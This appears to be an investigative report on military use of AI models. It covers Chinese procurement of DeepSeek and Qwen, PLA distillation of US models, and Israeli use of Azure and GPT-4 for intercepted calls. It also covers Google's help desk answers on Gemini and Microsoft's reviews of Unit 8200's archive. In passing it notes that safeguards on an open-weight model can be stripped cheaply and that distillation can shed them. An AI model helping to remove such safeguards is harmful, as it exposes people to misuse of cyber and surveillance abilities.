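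The weak point in Clegg's argument is that Llama added less for US agencies than for Chinese ones. American commands could already buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft, but the PLA had no comparable access to the best American models. How much China gained depends on what it could have used instead, and by late 2024 it had its own alternatives. That October, a Chinese military procurement notice specified GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, for a military office network.

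### Chinese models on military networks, 2025 and 2026

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the PLA's interest in Chinese open-weight models became much easier to document. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published that October, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which buyers explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek. That is a small number for a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day, but the institute also found some pilot systems under way. Reuters, which received the findings early, could not verify all the notices, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

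The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range (a practice environment for computer attack and defence) that worked with DeepSeek. The requirements included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The congressional committees' report, published on 20 November 2026, cites a later cyber range notice that uses the same two phrases.

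The Indian news agency IANS summarised other records from that report. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for comments on a software project that would run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access. A July notice asked for a local model to help write medical records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) notes that the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Tenders show what a buyer wanted, and some may never have led to a working system.

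In February 2025 Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that could carry out combat support on its own at 50 km/h and was "powered by DeepSeek", according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). This was a manufacturer's display, and Communist Party officials promoted it. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of military papers, patents and procurement by the security company Recorded Future, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted both Chinese and foreign models, including Meta's, for intelligence work. It considered the extent and effectiveness of that work unclear, and warned that contractors have reason to exaggerate.

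These findings support part of Meta's defence, since a stricter licence on Llama would not have kept language models from the PLA for long. But Llama may still have been useful to the PLA in 2023 and 2024, when its researchers were learning how to adapt such models. The models available now are also far stronger. According to the committees, the US standards agency NIST rated Zhipu's newest open-weight model the most capable yet at cyber work, and users could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

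Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, still makes an argument similar to Clegg's. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 he presented American open models as a necessary answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

### Whether any developer has found such use itself

No developer is publicly known to have found a military user of its open-weight model through its own monitoring. Journalists, research institutes and congressional investigators found the cases above in papers, patents and procurement notices. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, and Alibaba declined to comment on Qwen, according to DroneXL (2025). Neither company could see prompts sent to a model running on an isolated network.

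A developer could still know about military use through direct contact with the military. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US State Department spokesperson said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The congressional committees said that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Neither statement shows what the companies knew about particular uses.

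Chinese military researchers have also drawn on American models whose weights are not public, through distillation. They train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers and can then run the smaller one privately. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, partly based on Jamestown's research, found that PLA-linked institutions used distillation widely. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for software that monitors social media.

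A developer has a chance to notice distillation, unlike a download, because it requires sending questions to the original model on servers run by the developer or a cloud platform. Reuters and Jamestown nevertheless found these cases in published documents, as Reuters had found ChatBIT. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic said that it does not sell Claude in China and uses monitoring to detect violations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Anthropic did not claim to have caught the university's researchers. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards and pass sensitive abilities to systems beyond Anthropic's control.

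## January and February 2025: leaked records show Israel's use of OpenAI models

The Israeli military, like the Pentagon, got OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. It began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, about two months before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October and the war in Gaza began. Neither company announced the purchases. Journalists revealed them in January 2025 using leaked commercial records, and a second investigation followed in February.

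The reporters showed that the military's use of commercial AI rose steeply during the war and that intelligence officers used some of it to look for targets. They could not show what OpenAI's models contributed.

### Where the records came from

Drop Site News, a US investigative outlet, obtained documents and shared them with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and the Guardian. All four published their reports on 23 January 2025. The documents were commercial records from Israel's defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. The reporters also interviewed people in the ministry, the army and the arms industry, seven of whom confirmed that the army had become more dependent on commercial cloud services for its operations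 in Gaza.

The documents list dozens of military units as Azure customers. They include Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, and Ofek, the air force unit that manages the "target bank", a database of possible targets for air strikes. A customer listing is little evidence of how a unit used the service. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Revealed*, the Guardian's account of the same documents, that Ofek had used Microsoft's communications and messaging software during the offensive, a very different use from choosing targets with AI.

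The Associated Press (AP) published its own investigation on 18 February. Its reporters reviewed internal company data and documents, including the terms of a three-year, $133 million contract between Microsoft and the defence ministry that began in 2021. They interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. The AP did not explain how it got the company data, so its material may overlap with the documents Drop Site News obtained.

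Microsoft declined to comment to the AP and the Guardian, and nobody has publicly disputed the figures. In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold AI services to the Israeli military during the war, but said it had found no evidence that they were used to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported.

### What the numbers count

Cloud customers pay for what they use, and the figures in these reports measure that use. Microsoft measures each AI service in its own unit, such as characters of text for translation, hours of audio for transcription and tokens for GPT-4. The outlets did not say what common unit they used for their totals, though it may have been money.

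| Reported change | What it counts | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times, October 2023 | Monthly use of all Azure AI services | The month before the war | +972 Magazine |
| 64 times, March 2024 | Monthly use of all Azure AI services | September 2023 | Davies and Abraham |
| Nearly 200 times, March 2024 | Use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI | The week before the attack | Associated Press |
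| 20 times, from October 2023 | Use of GPT-4 | The months before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Up almost two thirds, first two months of the war | Use of Microsoft's servers for any purpose | Presumably the level before the war | Associated Press |
| Up 60%, first six months of the war | Average monthly use of Azure storage | The four months before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Doubled to over 13.6 petabytes by July 2024 | Data stored on Microsoft's servers | The time of the attack | Associated Press |

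The figures of 64 and nearly 200 describe the same month. The AP used a single week as its baseline and the January reporters used a whole month, which may explain much of the gap, though the two sets of data may also have covered different services. Either way, the military started from a low level. It had been buying GPT-4 only since August, so the twentyfold rise is measured against at most ten weeks when units were presumably still trying the model out. Its use could have multiplied many times and still been modest. The outlets didn't publish how much the military spent on the AI services or how much text it processed with them, so the eventual scale of use is unclear.

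The figures for servers and storage cover general cloud use, including databases and ordinary software as well as AI, and the stored data may be anything from intercepted calls to payroll files. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the military's central computing unit, Mamram, said in a July 2024 lecture that the army's own systems ran out of capacity when the ground invasion began in late October 2023, and that it went "outside, to the civilian world" for more. Some of the increase was therefore probably work that the army would otherwise have done on its own machines.

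That weakens an argument in the Drop Site News story *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025). Grim and Ahmed reported that the military's storage use had grown by more than 155% between June 2023 and April 2024, peaking just before the Rafah offensive that May. They treated this as an indicator of AI use because the two usually grow together. But storage use would also have grown this way if the army had run out of disks.

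According to +972 Magazine's report on the records, translation made up about half of the military's average monthly use of Azure's AI services during the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The rest included tools for turning speech into text and for analysing documents. Grim and Ahmed similarly put translation and the Azure OpenAI service together at almost 75%. Davies and Abraham were more cautious and wrote that OpenAI's tools reached a quarter "at one stage in 2024". If OpenAI's share was a quarter in March 2024, the military used OpenAI's models that month about 16 times as much as it had used all of Azure's AI services in September 2023.

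About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet or other public networks. The reporters took this as a sign that some of the use was for combat or intelligence, since an army has less reason to isolate its routine paperwork. But +972 Magazine could not tell from the documents whether GPT-4 was running on those systems. If it was, Microsoft might have seen little of what units typed.

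### From intercepted calls to targets

An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems told the AP that the military uses Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. He said officers can then search the text, for example to find a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document. Azure can also find passages in which people give each other directions, he said, and officers compare these with the military's own AI systems to work out locations.

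Gospel and Lavender are Israeli systems. The military launched Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in early 2021 to sort through its intelligence and suggest targets for strikes. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, using information such as family ties and intercepted calls. Nobody has shown that either program contains an OpenAI model, and Grim and Ahmed noted that the companies behind Lavender, if there were any, are unknown. Commercial tools could still affect the programs' results indirectly, because officers can use calls that software has transcribed and translated as evidence to check against a target file. The officer said that information also went from the targeting systems to Azure.

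Translation matters because many people reading the intercepts do not know Arabic. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025, reports that commanders in the West Bank can now read raw intelligence in Hebrew without asking Unit 8200's language centres. Sources told the magazine that this had led to more arrests.

The Israeli military told the AP that its tools make intelligence work more accurate and produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". It said that analysts examine each target independently together with high-ranking officers, and that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. Tal Mimran, a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military for ten years, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a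 single strike, while the military now approved hundreds a week. Sources had earlier told +972 Magazine that officers treated Lavender's output almost as if a person had made the decision, although the army knew that it was wrong about one time in ten. Faster approvals make those accounts easier to believe but do not prove them, since better preparation could also shorten a review.

### The errors officers described

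One intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation between Arabic and Hebrew. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". In one case the software chose the wrong meaning and the person checking the translation missed it at first, which could have put people talking about payments on target lists. The officer happened to be there and noticed the error.

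He also found a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" attached to several people's profiles as evidence against them. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students in one part of Gaza. He said it was the only incriminating material in those files, and that the people could have been wrongly flagged if he had not intervened. Another soldier described a different kind of mistake, in which AI flags a house because its owner is linked to Hamas, although the owner lives elsewhere. People then have to find out who is inside before a strike.

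These accounts do not show which company's software was at fault. The January documents list translation separately from GPT-4, so most of the translation probably ran on Microsoft's own service. Unit 8200 also has its own small language models that transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. The "payment" mistake could have come from any of these systems. The exam list may not have involved a language model, since the AP does not explain how the list got into the files.

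The AP also raised a concern about Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech and can translate it. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper sometimes invents text, including racial commentary and violent language. An invented threat in the transcript of a phone call could endanger the caller. But the company data that the AP reviewed did not show which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, and the January reports named only GPT-4. Nobody has shown that Whisper's errors affected the military's work.

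### Whether an OpenAI model influenced a strike

No published evidence connects an OpenAI model to a particular strike. Even much more detailed consumption figures could not provide that evidence, because they show only how much of a service a customer used. They don't show what the texts were about, who read the results or what anyone then decided. Two units that translated the same number of hours of calls would have the same figures, even if only one used the translations to plan bombing.

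The AP examined one strike closely but could not determine what part AI had played. In November 2023 Hoda Hijazi was driving away from the fighting on the Lebanese border with her mother and three daughters when an Israeli air strike hit the car. The strike killed her mother and the girls, aged 10, 12 and 14. An intelligence officer told the AP that AI had helped to pinpoint all targets in the previous three years. He thought that in this case AI had probably identified a house, other intelligence had placed somebody there, and the car had later left the house. He said people in the target room would have decided to strike, and the error could have happened at any stage. A second source with knowledge of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake.

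The officer was inferring what had probably happened, and he did not mention a commercial model. A military spokesperson denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target, which is the question that matters here. An outsider would need the target file and a record of which software had produced each item in it to answer that question.

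Heidy Khlaaf, the safety specialist who had criticised OpenAI's policy change a year earlier, told the AP that its findings were the first confirmation of commercial AI models "directly being used in warfare". That description fits the translation and search tools, which an officer who used them had linked to targeting, but it goes too far for OpenAI's models. Davies and Abraham, who had the documents, wrote that it was not clear how the military had used those models or whether they had supported combat or intelligence work. GPT-4 might have been helping Unit 8200 summarise intercepted calls, or it might equally have been writing software or drafting letters for Mamram.

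### What OpenAI knew

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Israeli army set up an intelligence team to explore military uses for such models, one of its officers, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in a 2024 lecture. +972 Magazine reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had earlier turned down Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model and refused to let the unit install it on an internal, offline system. The magazine gave no date for the refusal, but its account places it before the war. It did not make clear whether its information about the refusal came from Sayedoff or from its unnamed sources. OpenAI declined to comment.

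If the report is right, at least some people at OpenAI knew that Israeli military intelligence wanted the model and decided against supplying it. They may have been applying the ban on "military and warfare", which was still in OpenAI's policy, or been unwilling to let an outside organisation hold the model's files. In August 2023 the Israeli army began buying GPT-4 from Microsoft anyway. Unit 8200 was an Azure customer, but the documents do not show whether it bought GPT-4.

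The refusal had little practical effect on the army overall, but it mattered to the intelligence unit, Unit 8200, which went on to develop its own large language model with help from reservists who worked in the technology industry. One source said the model had been trained on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians. OpenAI's refusal was only one of the reasons for building it. Sayedoff said existing models could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the spoken dialects in the army's recordings. This is another reason to doubt that GPT-4 was used much on intercepted calls, at least early in the war.

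Davies and Abraham noted that the Israeli military's use of the Azure OpenAI service began to climb around the time OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, in January 2024. The war is enough to explain the growth, and the army had already been buying GPT-4 for five months despite the ban, though the timing suggests the policy change may have contributed.

OpenAI did not answer when reporters for the January stories asked what it knew about the Israeli military's use of its products. A spokesperson said, "OpenAI does not have a partnership with the IDF" (Israel Defense Forces). The spokesperson also cited the updated usage policy and its rule against weapons and injury to the Guardian. In February, OpenAI also told the AP that it had no partnership with the IDF.

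The statement is consistent with the records because Microsoft was the supplier, and the same was true of OpenAI's answer about US Africa Command three months earlier. In the statement, OpenAI did not deny that the army was using its models or that the company knew. OpenAI also did not tell the reporters whether it had asked Microsoft if the Israeli military was complying with the policy OpenAI cited.

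Under Microsoft's terms, OpenAI could not have read the prompts, but it could have learned the customer's name in other ways, such as from Microsoft's sales staff or people in the industry. In August 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported on Dembinsky's lecture, in which the Azure logo appeared on the screen behind her as she praised the "crazy wealth of services, big data, and AI" that cloud companies offered. Readers could have inferred from that report that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's AI services in the war, but not that those services included GPT-4. The AP had spoken to people from OpenAI but reported nothing from them about what the company's management knew.

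According to +972 Magazine, OpenAI knew of Unit 8200's interest when it refused the unit's request. It knew of the purchases by January 2025 at the latest, when reporters contacted it. No email, contract or witness has surfaced to show whether it learned of them in between.

Microsoft was much better placed to know. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the defence ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering and consulting from Microsoft for about $10 million, and some Microsoft staff worked with units on military bases. At least nine employees in Israel managed the military's account, which had at least 635 subscriptions listed under the names of units, bases and code words. Microsoft's support team answered about 130 direct requests from the military in the first ten months of the war. One, sent about two weeks after the attack from the base that houses Unit 8200, asked Microsoft to postpone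 maintenance for the rest of the year because an interruption could affect "life-saving systems". With that much contact, Microsoft almost certainly knew it was serving military units, though its engineers may have known little about the content of the data.

### Google's support desk

Google trains Gemini and also runs the cloud service that sells it, so the developer and the platform were the same company. In February 2026, a former employee's allegation that Google staff had helped an Israeli military contractor became public. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a confidential complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the internal documents that came with it.

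According to those documents, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help in July 2024. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint calls a contractor for the military. The sender said a bug sometimes stopped Gemini from identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, and wanted it to do so more reliably. Google's support staff offered suggestions and ran their own tests. Another Google employee, who worked on the Israeli military's account according to the complaint, received a copy of the first message. After several exchanges, the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself.

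Google's public AI principles at the time ruled out using AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The whistleblower argued that Google had broken both promises and had misled investors by repeating them in filings to the regulator. Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, which was similar to the work in the request from the Israeli address.

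Google did not dispute that the request existed or that its staff had answered it. A spokesperson said staff had given "standard, help desk information", as they would to any customer, and no further technical assistance. This is hard to reconcile with the internal tests in the documents. The company's main defence was that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which the spokesperson said "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

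The Washington Post pointed out that Google's separate video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then for 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would buy about 1,300 minutes, or nearly 39 hours of footage including the free minutes. Gemini has its own prices, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that a small account could pay for useful testing, but hardly for supplying an army with continuous surveillance. The size of the bill does not affect whether the principles allowed the task.

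The complaint links the request to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. The Israeli military and CloudEx did not respond to the newspaper, and the SEC, which does not have to investigate a complaint, declined to comment. The documents therefore support only the finding that Google staff helped someone with an Israeli military address to use Gemini on aerial video of soldiers and vehicles. It is unknown whether the software ever worked well enough for the customer to rely on it.

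Even so, Google had far more information than OpenAI is known to have had. The sender's address identified the military, and the question described the use. The Washington Post does not report that anyone on the support staff asked what the footage was for. Google's statement that it treated the request like any other suggests that its help desk had no special procedure for military customers, at least for small ones. If so, senior managers may not have known about the exchange, even though the support staff had enough information to recognise the military use.

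Google had seen signs of military interest before this request. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 on other internal documents, which showed employees hurrying to give the Israeli military more access to AI in the weeks after the October 2023 attack. One warned colleagues that Israel might otherwise turn to Amazon, Google's partner in a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* reported that Israel was still asking for access to more advanced technology, including Gemini, as late as November 2024. Google had said publicly that its government contract was not directed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In February 2025, six months before the former employee filed the complaint, it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

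## May to September 2025: Microsoft investigates its own customer

Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its products twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In May it said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. In September, after journalists reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft disabled some of the military's cloud storage and AI services. The company says it made this decision without opening any of the military's files.

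### The first review

Microsoft (2025) announced the result of its first review on 15 May, in an unsigned post on its corporate website. Employees and members of the public had raised concerns about that winter's press reports. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm for more fact-finding. Together they interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents.

Microsoft said it had found "no evidence to date" that Azure or its AI technologies had been used to target or harm people in the conflict in Gaza. It also said it had no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct, which require human oversight and access controls and forbid harmful uses that the law prohibits.

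Microsoft's finding of no evidence of harm carries little weight, since its employees had no reason to hold the Israeli target files that might have contained such evidence. Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, noted that Microsoft also did not say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. The company declined to answer their questions about how its AI models helped to translate, sort and analyse intelligence for choosing targets.

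Microsoft confirmed that it supplied the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. It had also given the Israeli government "limited emergency support" in the weeks after the October 2023 attack to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. So Microsoft could examine how Israel wanted to use its technology, at least when a request fell outside the normal contract.

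Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software "on their own servers or other devices". It also could not see into the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies run, and its reviews covered neither. These gaps limited the reviews but had little to do with the journalists' reporting, which mostly concerned Azure. The phone recordings reported three months later were stored in Microsoft's own data centres.

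Microsoft's announcement came weeks after employees had interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief (Combs 2025, *Microsoft Gaza accusations*). Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, found it remarkable that a company was dictating terms of use to a government at war. Cindy Cohn, who headed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed some transparency but thought Microsoft had left many questions unanswered. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, demanded the full report. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after he helped organise a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters, called the statement a "PR stunt".

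### Millions of phone calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a more specific investigation, based on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how the project began.

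Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021. He had worked on surveillance in the West Bank since a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but not those of the whole population.

In late 2021 Sariel met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the company's headquarters and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Engineers from both organisations then worked together daily to build it, and some of Microsoft's engineers had served in the unit. Several Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

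The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The Guardian said the Dutch total was equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. That comparison only illustrates the scale, because the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, and other units may have stored different kinds of material.

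Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the archive. Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. These accounts all come from unnamed people. The documents are stronger evidence of the storage and of Microsoft's close work with the unit, but the summaries of the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians.

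Microsoft said its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known the unit was using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. It said Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. After publication, the Israeli military denied that it was working, or had ever worked, with Microsoft to store or process data. Microsoft's own findings soon cast serious doubt on that denial.

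### What the second reviewers opened

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with a technical consulting firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave employees the first results on 25 September.

Smith began with two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation". According to his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), the reviewers therefore concentrated on "Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, and email and messaging communications". He added that "at no point has Microsoft accessed" the Israel Ministry of Defense's customer content.

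Customer content is what the customer puts into the service, such as recordings, files and prompts, along with the answers to those prompts. Business records are what Microsoft produces by running its business. They can show which subscription used how much storage, in which country, and what the customer told Microsoft's staff about it, but not whether a particular file is a phone call or a payroll backup, unless somebody wrote that down.

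Microsoft found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith did not say whether the evidence supported any other elements. Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) went further than Smith, reporting that the company had determined that the Israeli military was using its products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith said Microsoft was acting to ensure that its services were not used for that purpose, but did not say that it had confirmed what the stored files contained.

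| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 May 2025, with the result | 15 August 2025, at the start |
| Outside investigators | A law firm, still unnamed | Covington & Burling and a consulting firm |
| Concern | Use of Azure and AI to target or harm civilians | Storage of phone calls from mass surveillance |
| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails, messages and other business records |
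| Customer content | Microsoft did not say | Not opened |
| Result | No evidence of harm or of a breach of terms | Evidence for parts of the Guardian's report; some services disabled |

### Why the results differed

The second team also worked without access to customer content and still found evidence, so Microsoft's refusal to open that content cannot explain why the first review found nothing. Much of the material the second team used must already have existed in the spring. The unit had been working with Microsoft since 2021, and internal documents from 2023 included an estimate that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

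The most convincing explanation is that the Guardian told the second team where to look. Its report named a unit, a kind of data, a service and a country, so investigators could check the storage records for the Netherlands and read the emails of the employees who had set up the system. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not get because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft could use its business records to corroborate the allegation, but the allegation first had to come from someone who knew what was in the files.

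Still, Microsoft already had a strong hint, because the Associated Press had reported in February that Israeli officers used Azure to process intelligence from mass surveillance. Microsoft's May statement, however, described the concern as one about targeting and harm. It did not mention the ban on mass surveillance, which Smith later said the company had upheld for more than two decades. An employee who knew that Azure held millions of phone calls could truthfully have told the first reviewers that he had seen no evidence of anyone being harmed. The narrower question does not excuse Microsoft's other conclusion in May, that it had found no breach of its terms at all.

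The first reviewers may also have missed what staff in Israel knew. An intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer indications of the project's purpose than appeared in the documents. The source said the unit was not supposed to explain the project but had told Microsoft that its servers were full and that the data were audio files. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said. The Guardian reported that the unit had also told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. If these accounts are right, the first reviewers did not interview the people who knew, asked them the wrong questions, or were not told.

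Microsoft's later reforms make the last possibility somewhat more likely. In 2026 it promised to review how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States and to give staff clearer guidance on them. An Israeli employee with a clearance may be forbidden by law to tell American colleagues what a military customer is doing. Microsoft has not said that this happened, or published an account of what its Israeli managers told either team.

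Pressure from employees and investors is a weaker explanation for the different findings. It was already strong in May, when it helped bring about a review that cleared the customer. It grew over the summer. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual developers' conference in May, and in July 60 investors with shares worth $80 million asked the company to re-examine how it monitored customers who misuse AI. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) describes protesters occupying Smith's office in late August, but the second review had started by then. Pressure probably made Microsoft more willing to investigate again and act on the result, but it could not have created the records that the reviewers found.

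### What Microsoft cut off

Microsoft told the Israeli defence ministry that it would "cease and disable" specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name Unit 8200, but he was responding to the report about it, and others took him to mean that unit. He also did not say how many subscriptions were involved. The records leaked in January had listed at least 635 for the military as a whole. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

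Microsoft wrote in its June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with Microsoft's terms. Microsoft did not disclose the ministry's reply, but it mentioned press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform. If the ministry did move the data, Microsoft no longer hosted the archive, but the surveillance continued.

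An unnamed Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had reason to play down the loss, but the unit could probably have replaced ordinary cloud storage fairly easily. Nasr called the decision an "unprecedented win" but said Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit.

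Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision and urged Microsoft to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) reported that in October a group of organisations published a letter asking the company to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Microsoft has not done all that these groups asked. In June 2026 it still listed software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, among what it provided to the ministry.

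### What the case says about frontier models

Most of the evidence in this case concerns the storage of recordings, which requires no AI model. Smith mentioned "AI services" when describing both the evidence and the disabled products, but did not name any. Neither +972 Magazine's August report nor Microsoft's statements mentioned OpenAI. Analysts could make little use of millions of recorded calls without software that turns speech into text, so the disabled services may well have included transcription or translation, which Microsoft sells as separate products. They may have included GPT-4, but no public evidence shows that they did.

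The case is more useful for showing what a cloud platform can learn about a military customer. Microsoft could connect the customer's identity, the volume and location of its storage, and internal correspondence about the project. Use of a language model would leave less evidence, because billing records would not show what a unit had used GPT-4 for, and no huge archive of audio would build up in a foreign data centre. Investigators would depend even more on what employees had heard from the customer.

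For language models, Microsoft may also have had prompts flagged by its abuse monitoring, unless the Israeli military was exempt from that monitoring, which is not public. Smith said the reviewers had not opened customer content, so they presumably did not read any stored prompts. A company that does not open customer content can still detect misuse through routine monitoring, but it gives up the most direct evidence when a journalist alleges that a customer has broken the rules.

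Because Microsoft controlled the servers, it could also act on what it found by disabling subscriptions during the war, without the customer's consent. OpenAI had no such control, and if GPT-4 was among the disabled services, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to tell it. Neither company has said whether they discussed the case.

### Continued disputes in 2026

In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal asking the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked. On 7 May 2026 EFF, Amnesty International, Access Now and two other groups asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation. Reports soon followed that Microsoft had fired the general manager of its Israeli business. EFF complained that the public should not have to infer the connection between the dismissal and the investigation. Microsoft's final summary did not mention the dismissal, so the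 connection remains unconfirmed.

That summary, published the following month, contained few new facts. Covington had finished its work after the September announcement, and Microsoft said its factual findings "remain the same". The company did not publish the law firm's report. In the summary, Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew its May 2025 conclusion that it had found no evidence of harm.

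Most of the new material concerned Microsoft's procedures. The company said it was changing how it reviews national security work before signing a contract, and would periodically reconsider its policies when the scope of a project or political circumstances changed. It promised employees better guidance and training. Staff could already report concerns about misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wished, through a new section of an internal portal. None of these measures involves looking at customers' content, but they could bring local knowledge to headquarters sooner if employees are legally free to share it.

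Protests continued in 2026, when activists demonstrated at Microsoft's developers' conference in San Francisco, according to ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*. In August, organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military, a year after workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters, KIRO 7 reported in *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

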